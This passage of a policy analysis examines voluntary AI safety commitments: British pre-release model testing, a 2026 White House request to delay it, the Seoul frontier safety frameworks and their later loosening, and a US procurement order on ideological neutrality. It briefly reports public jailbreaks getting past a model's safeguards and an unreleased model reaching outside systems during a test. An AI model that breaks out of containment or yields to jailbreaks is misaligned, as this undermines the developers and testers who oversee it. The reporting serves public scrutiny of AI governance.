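The seven companies that had signed at the White House in July all published policies in response to Donelan's request, with Google DeepMind answering for Google. They had recently written down their safety practices for the US government, so doing the same for Britain took little extra work.

A team led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge compared the answers with the government's list and found large differences between companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, ranked Anthropic's answer first but thought all the answers fell well short of what the danger required. Anthropic had published its main policy on dangerous capabilities in September, more than a month before the summit, so its high rank is weak evidence of what the British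 request achieved.

Early access was harder to get because it could delay a launch and expose an unfinished product. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know which tests the institute was running, how long they would take, and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. London-based Google DeepMind had come closest. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not satisfy every country separately, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

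Three of the largest developers had gone almost six months without delivering what the summit's hosts had announced, and none seems to have faced consequences.

Access then improved, and Anthropic gave the institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. Britain had also signed an agreement with the United States that spring. IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* reported that the British institute and its new American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, planned a common approach to testing and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that the two companies had signed memorandums giving the US institute access to new models before and after release. The institutes soon went beyond their original plan, jointly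 testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models launched in late 2024.

In the joint tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best model the testers compared it with. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, as they did with other models of the time. But the institutes did not say whether either model was fit for release, and both were already on sale when the results came out.

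### The institute's position by 2026

In May 2026, the US government extended its own testing to Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memorandums. Most of the American developers that the British institute wanted to work with therefore also had a testing arrangement with their own government.

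In Britain, access to models still depended on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need legislation to gain that power. They still consider the institute highly effective, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release.

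In June, the US government had shown its power over foreign access by imposing export controls on Anthropic. The controls barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using the company's most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but one source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The US government later restored access, but by September Anthropic had seen how an American export restriction could affect its business.

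### September 2026: two governments, one queue

Around the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to selected American organisations but not to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That can only be true of the period since mid-2024, because Politico had reported that Anthropic released its March 2024 models without the institute testing them first.

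Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said in response to questions that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In the week of the Mythos release, the institute tested OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra.

On 22 September Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), who summarised their report in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National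 Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

The official told Politico that the White House wanted US systems to be secure before partners received the models. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so patching first makes some sense. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

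A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, and Bloomberg got none from OpenAI. Neither outlet received a reply from the White House press office. Nobody seems to have published the request, so its terms are known only from what unnamed officials told reporters.

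The White House reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models "without running afoul" of the administration, in the words of the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again.

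Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, at least five weeks by 11 October.

### Which request weighed more

The two governments' requests did not have to conflict. If a company finishes a model 30 days before launch and the American review takes 20, British testers still have 10 days. If the review takes all 30, the company can postpone the launch to give them time. So if Anthropic had already received the American request when it released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, it put the British request behind both the American one and its own schedule.

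The inequality from the discussion of threats helps explain this choice. To use invented figures, suppose that ignoring Washington carries a 10% chance of another export block that would cost the company $1 billion, while ignoring London carries a 50% chance of losing help and goodwill worth $20 million. The expected loss is $100 million from ignoring Washington and $10 million from ignoring London, even though Britain is five times as likely to react. Obeying a request to withhold a model also costs the company little, so Washington needed only a modest threat, and it had carried out a large one three months earlier.

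The Anthropic case calls for caution. The company withheld Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before anyone reported the White House request. The official's remark about a policy for every new model suggests that the request predated the report, and Butcher writes that the request prompted Anthropic's restriction, but no source gives the date the company received it. Mythos 5.1 was also closed to foreign organisations in general. Anthropic may have been trying to avoid another dispute over exports, in which case the British institute lost access because it was foreign.

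OpenAI's conduct is less clear. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models. This claim goes further than Reuters' report of a request, and neither company confirmed it. The institute tested Astra early in the month, which could fit the American policy if US agencies had finished with the model first. There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld a particular model because the White House asked.

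Accounts also differ on how forceful the White House was. Butcher describes an order and a ban, while Reuters describes a request. None of the reports identifies a statute or formal order behind the White House's action. If it was only a request, at least one developer probably treated it as an instruction. The reported return of access once the White House changed its mind supports that reading. British officials appear to have reached the same conclusion, since they lobbied Washington to get the models back.

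### New institutions, but the same launch dates?

Defenders of the Bletchley process can point to what governments built afterwards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes similar to Britain's in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. Several of them, and independent evaluators, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests. Officials in different countries now also use the same terms, including "frontier models", "evaluations" and "dangerous capabilities". Companies used these terms at the next summit, in Seoul, when they promised to publish safety frameworks.

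It is less clear how much of this the declaration caused. Britain already had its taskforce and promises of access by June 2023, and Biden's order gave American officials their own testing work in the same week as the summit. The summit probably brought some announcements forward, since governments like to have something to announce at such events. China's signature may be the only result that required the declaration itself, and it did not bring Chinese companies into the testing plan.

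Sceptics reply that no developer is known to have cancelled or postponed a model because of Bletchley, which seems correct and is supported by the 2024 tests. However, testers can change a product without delaying its launch. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025) that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. A company's account of its own cooperation is likely to be flattering, but it would have little reason to invent the flaws. The testing arrangement therefore affected what some developers shipped, though the institute's staff and their access deserve more credit than the declaration.

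### Four requests, four tests

The four tests give quite different results for the declaration, the two British requests and the American one.

| Expectation | Changed conduct | Costly to refuse | Checked | Reach and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None that anyone has traced to it | No | No | Many governments, no developers |
| Publish safety policies, 2023 | Seven companies published, partly from existing policies | No sign of it | By outside reviewers, from documents | One round of answers |
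| Let Britain test before release, from 2023 | Yes for some developers, mostly from mid-2024 | No | By officials who examined the models | Mainly large American developers; interrupted in 2026 |
| Let the US test first, 2026 | Probably, in the case of Mythos 5.1 | Probably, after the June export block | Easy to observe, since the institute either had a model or did not | Two or three developers, for a matter of weeks |

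Early access is most useful for checking models, because officials can see for themselves what a model does. But they can't require the company to fix any problems they find.

The arrangement has the least reach over developers outside the United States and Britain. The AI Security Institute has tested the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models with openly published weights, and found them similar to closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testers can download an open model without permission, but by then so can everyone else, and the developer cannot take it back. Testing closed models early gives governments some warning of abilities that may be freely available within the year.

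Since the September episode, British ministers have talked more about rules. Narayan planned to announce tighter duties for operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, according to Butcher, but those duties would not entitle the institute to see a model. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records. He wants a G20 deal in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If the G20 deal is another declaration,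 the institute will still need a developer's consent, and perhaps Washington's, to test whether those methods work on such systems.

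## The Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments asked developers to publish safety frameworks by a set date. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day, 21 May. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. China's government did not sign the declaration that states agreed there, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy.

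### A document and a date

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that specifies which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies had almost nine months to do this, with a deadline of the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which also covers what companies should put in a framework. A company sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "intolerable" without safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and describes the safeguards that will keep risk below them. The company also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards would be enough. None of the eight White House commitments would have stopped a launch, so on paper this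 promise was a much bigger concession.

The text gives companies a lot of discretion, however. They choose their own thresholds and take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". They may change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons for it. The promises apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that it has none. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of existing practices, from red-teaming to labelling AI-generated images, that repeats the White House commitments almost item by item.

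The Seoul pledge is still much easier to check than the Bletchley Declaration, whose phrase "context-appropriate transparency" is too vague to verify. After the deadline of 11 February 2025, anyone could visit a signatory's website and see whether it had a framework. The deadline also meant that a company could not keep saying it was working on one.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Four more companies signed three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, the last two of which are Chinese. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such policies in 2023.

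| Response by December 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Published later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Published in early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft only) | 7 |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

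IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both among the eight of twenty signatories that failed, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. xAI was late, with a draft in February 2025 but no final version until August.

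Three companies published their frameworks before the pledge, so it cannot be the reason they did so. Governments based the Seoul text on those frameworks, so complying took these companies almost no extra effort.

The seven frameworks from early 2025 are better evidence that the pledge changed something. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already counted all twelve frameworks in late March, so even the slowest of the seven companies was at most about six weeks late with its first version. By December, no other signatory had published one. If companies had written frameworks purely for their own reasons, the publication dates would probably have been more spread out.

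Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain the rush. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order three weeks before the Paris summit. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance called for "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, and the American and British governments refused to sign the summit's joint statement (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Seven companies published anyway. They may not have wanted to be missing from a list that included their competitors. The European Union was also drafting a code of practice that would call for similar documents, which gave companies with European customers another reason to write one.

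### Publishing a framework and accepting a limit

A company can meet the deadline with a document that would never stop it from doing anything. Some of the twelve frameworks that METR compares in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* might fit this description. The Seoul text called for capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

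Only six frameworks contain all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By late 2025, 60% of the signatories had published a framework, but only 30% had published one with the main elements of the promise.

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development.

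Other companies addressed different dangers or used less firm language. Cohere focuses on problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and leaves out self-replication and nuclear risks because it considers the research on them immature. METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure such differences in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for a topic the company never mentions, to 100%. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher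 than a statement that it "may".

The four groups count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which averages to 34%, the highest result. OpenAI followed with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores are very low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also calculated that a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without inventing anything, although a rule that suits one company may not suit another.

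Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But all twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, make the final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Outsiders can learn from a clear procedure who will decide, but if the amount of acceptable risk is vague, they can't tell whether the decision broke the policy.

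The scores also help show what the pledge achieved. The three companies that published before Seoul average 29%, and the other nine average 16%. Some of this gap is due to the size and experience of the leading developers, and all three had since revised their frameworks. Still, the gap fits a familiar pattern in which a deadline leads companies to write documents they would not otherwise have written, but the documents are not very demanding.

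Stelling and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, scored only what companies had put in writing. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too high.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Signatories promised to publish a framework and to be open about how they applied it. The best-known dispute over that openness followed Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google called the model its most capable yet and soon offered it to all its free users, but on the day of release it published nothing about safety tests.

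Google told reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, would come with the full launch. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results. The document reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

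In August, 60 members of both houses of the UK Parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who had tested each model.

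Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public. Google also told TIME that three outside organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received the model.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the promise. Signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did so internally. They also promised to be transparent with the public about their assessments, but they set no deadline for this, as they did for publishing the framework. A report published 22 or 34 days after release is therefore not late under the text. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise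 to assess risks before deployment.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help assess their models. Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about this in April, and its technical reports did not settle the matter. It gave a proper answer only in August, five months after release. The commitments set no deadline for this explanation either, but it is hard to call Google transparent while it was declining to provide it.

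The "experimental" label is the weakest part of Google's defence. If a company can offer a model to hundreds of millions of people and still say it has not deployed it, a promise to do something before deployment has little force.

Other developers were also slow to publish safety reports. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

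The British government did not take up the complaint. In July, before the letter, a member of Parliament had asked about Google's compliance, and the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark did not say whether Google had done so or what would happen if it had not, and she welcomed the company's latest framework. Public criticism led Google to release some names, which appears to be more than the government achieved.

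### Companies rewrite their own limits

Companies wrote the frameworks, so they can rewrite them. Four leading developers loosened theirs within about a year of the Paris summit.

| Company | Revision | What it loosened | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The risks may change when a rival acts |
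| xAI | August 2025 | It dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and often replaced "would" with "may" | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, 2025 | It made several thresholds less precise and may weigh added risk against what competitors have released | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | It removed its promise to pause development on its own | A long public statement of reasons |

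Some of these changes sound minor but make a promise much harder to check. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. Without a figure, outsiders have much less basis for arguing about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

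xAI's revision came soon after a model launch. Its draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but it is exactly the situation in which a company should explain itself, and the Seoul text required it to do so.

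Clauses about competitors raise a different problem. Suppose two developers each promise strong safeguards unless the other releases a similar model without them. If one releases a model with weak safeguards, the other may relax its own, and a third company can point to both. Each company has followed its policy, but none is still required to keep strong safeguards. OpenAI tried to prevent this by attaching conditions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and that the revision divided safety experts.

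A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a careless competitor already offers a dangerous ability, a cautious company that holds back its own model may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But every developer can make the same argument, which is why governments might want a common limit.

Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because its promise to pause had been the clearest. Under the old policy, the company would stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could show that the model was safe. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Some safeguards for the most capable models, such as protecting model weights against the most skilled state hackers, might be impossible for one company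 to achieve. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with its own plans, published separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The public may learn more from these reports than from a pause clause that nobody expected to use.

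Critics still felt misled. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered all such commitments worthless.

Anthropic clearly followed the part of the Seoul text that lets companies change their approach if they explain why. But that permission covers how a company keeps risk below its thresholds. It less plausibly covers removing a promise to stop, since the signatories committed to stopping when safeguards fail.

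The frameworks have still had some effect. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. During the pause it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems in a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger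 safeguards.

These are real burdens, and a company that treated its framework as public relations would probably have avoided them. But both companies had frameworks before Seoul, and a security incident is a strong reason to act even without a pledge.

### Easy to check, free to ignore

The promise to publish a safety framework changed companies' conduct more clearly than anything in the White House commitments or the Bletchley Declaration. Several companies published their first frameworks close to the agreed date. There is no comparable evidence that the promise to withhold a dangerous model changed what companies did. No company is known to have cancelled a model because of the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic has withdrawn its own version of the promise.

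Companies that did not publish frameworks faced few consequences. Six signatories published nothing, and no government appears to have penalised any of them. Companies that never signed, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not published frameworks by late 2025 either, and faced no known penalty.

METR needed no legal power to check whether a company had published a framework. Checking the contents was harder, and Stelling and colleagues had to make 780 separate judgements to compare twelve documents. Nobody outside the companies can routinely check whether they follow their frameworks. Only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to regular outside reviews of compliance, and Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure.

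The pledge had a wider geographic reach than the White House commitments, with signatories from the Middle East and Asia, but its reach among Chinese developers was mostly nominal. It has lasted through changes of government in London and Washington, partly because companies can easily loosen their frameworks instead of abandoning the pledge.

### From pledge to statute

Several governments have since written safety frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. They must describe the thresholds they use for dangerous capabilities, as the Seoul signatories agreed to do. Developers still choose those thresholds themselves, but they can now be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own framework.

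From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty to publish on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds an outside check, the main thing the Seoul pledge lacked. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

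By contrast, the European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without such a level, the framework could no longer give any warning.

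The fines may be too small to stop a launch. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost a company $40 million, so even a certain fine of $1 million would be far cheaper than waiting. But a regulator could find several violations, and a company might fear the publicity or a lawsuit more than the fine. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be difficult to fine a company for not pausing if it had promised only that it "may" pause.

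Companies have responded by writing separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) followed in May with one that covers California's law and the EU code. OpenAI says its original framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separating the documents is sensible, but it may keep a company's more ambitious promises out of the one that regulators read first.

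The similarity between the Seoul pledge and these laws suggests that the pledge helped prepare the way for them rather than delaying them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, predicted on the day of the signing that the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks, including its own, informed the laws in California, New York and the EU. By the time legislators acted, most large American developers already had a framework, so a law requiring one required little new work from them and gave them less reason to oppose it. The pledge was only partly responsible, because the leading companies' frameworks predated it and the EU had nearly finished its AI Act before the summit.

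The best evidence for delay comes from Britain. On the day of the signing, Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that July, had campaigned on requiring leading developers to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had postponed its plans for AI regulation. TIME attributes the postponement to a wish to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach, a motive that would have applied whether or not companies had signed anything in Seoul.

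## The 2025 order on ideological bias in AI bought by the US government

In Seoul, governments had asked developers to set limits for themselves, but President Trump approached developers as a customer. On 23 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which restricts the language models that US agencies may buy. The order binds the agencies, so a developer can ignore it unless it wants to sell to them, directly or through a contractor.

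### Two principles for language models

Agency heads may buy only models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

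The second principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Trump told officials to let companies meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). Read literally, the principle would let an agency buy a model with a political slant if the developer disclosed it.

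Trump also wrote that federal officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work when companies sell them to private customers. But at the signing he encouraged all American companies to "join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order is a rule for government purchasing, but with this remark he addressed an informal expectation to the whole industry.

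### How agencies put the principles into contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 120 days to write guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) kept both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI".

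Agencies must ask every seller for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and performs, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the guidance "relatively limited" in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, because it bars no particular model and mainly requires disclosure. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

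The contract terms have more force. If a seller breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system. Vought told agencies to make compliance a condition of payment and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

Agencies wrote quite different clauses. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It was stricter than the president's order because it restored the reference to DEI and left out the exception for judgements that users can find out about. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made a detailed clause mandatory.

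Companies objected. GSA revised the draft in June and had received more than 75 comments by August, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractors' association wrote that companies reselling or operating somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

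GSA gave way on much of this. The clause it released at the end of September mostly dropped both the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Clause | What the contractor promises | Who checks for bias | If the contractor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Default answers that favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | The contractor, which gives the agency summaries on request | Free repairs, then withheld payment, a poor performance record or termination |
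| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful and neutral answers | The government, with tests it need not disclose | Suspension; removal costs after termination |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually | The government, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

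The final GSA clause took effect on 19 October. The next day, a Pentagon official, John Tenaglia, sent military buyers template contract language that still contained both principles. He also reminded them that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) adds that buyers may adapt the templates to each purchase. The promises a developer has to make about neutrality therefore depend on which agency is buying.

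### When a condition for one buyer changes everyone's model

A developer could respond to a federal purchasing condition by changing its main model for everyone, maintaining a second version for the government, or giving up federal sales.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, half of it profit, and a separate government version would cost it $20 million a year. The table gives the yearly cost of each option, depending on how much the developer sells to the government and how much other business it would lose by changing the main model.

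| Federal share of revenue | Other revenue lost if the main model changes | Cost of giving up federal sales | Cost of a separate version | Cost of changing the main model | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | $100m | $20m | $4.9m | Change the main model |
| 2% | 1% | $100m | $20m | $49m | Build a separate version |
| 0.1% | 1% | $5m | $20m | $50m | Give up federal sales |

If federal sales make up 2% of the developer's revenue, it would change its main model to keep the government as a customer only if this cost it less than about 2% of its other revenue. If it could make a separate version for the government, that limit would fall to about 0.4%. So when federal sales are a small part of the business, the condition ends up applying to everyone's model only if other customers hardly mind the change.

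If other customers would prefer a more neutral model, the developer has a reason to build one even without the order. The order makes a difference only in the narrow range of cases where the change is slightly unpopular or takes some engineering work. Its influence is therefore hard to detect, because a company is most willing to apply the government's condition to all its customers when it had little reason to resist the change.

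A separate version may also be quite cheap to make. Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably affect how even-handed a model is. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two co-authors made many models more neutral with a small change to the prompt. GSA's March draft provided for tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a special prompt might have been enough to pass. But the order concerns how companies develop their models, and agencies may ask about training, which few developers would want to do twice for a frontier model.

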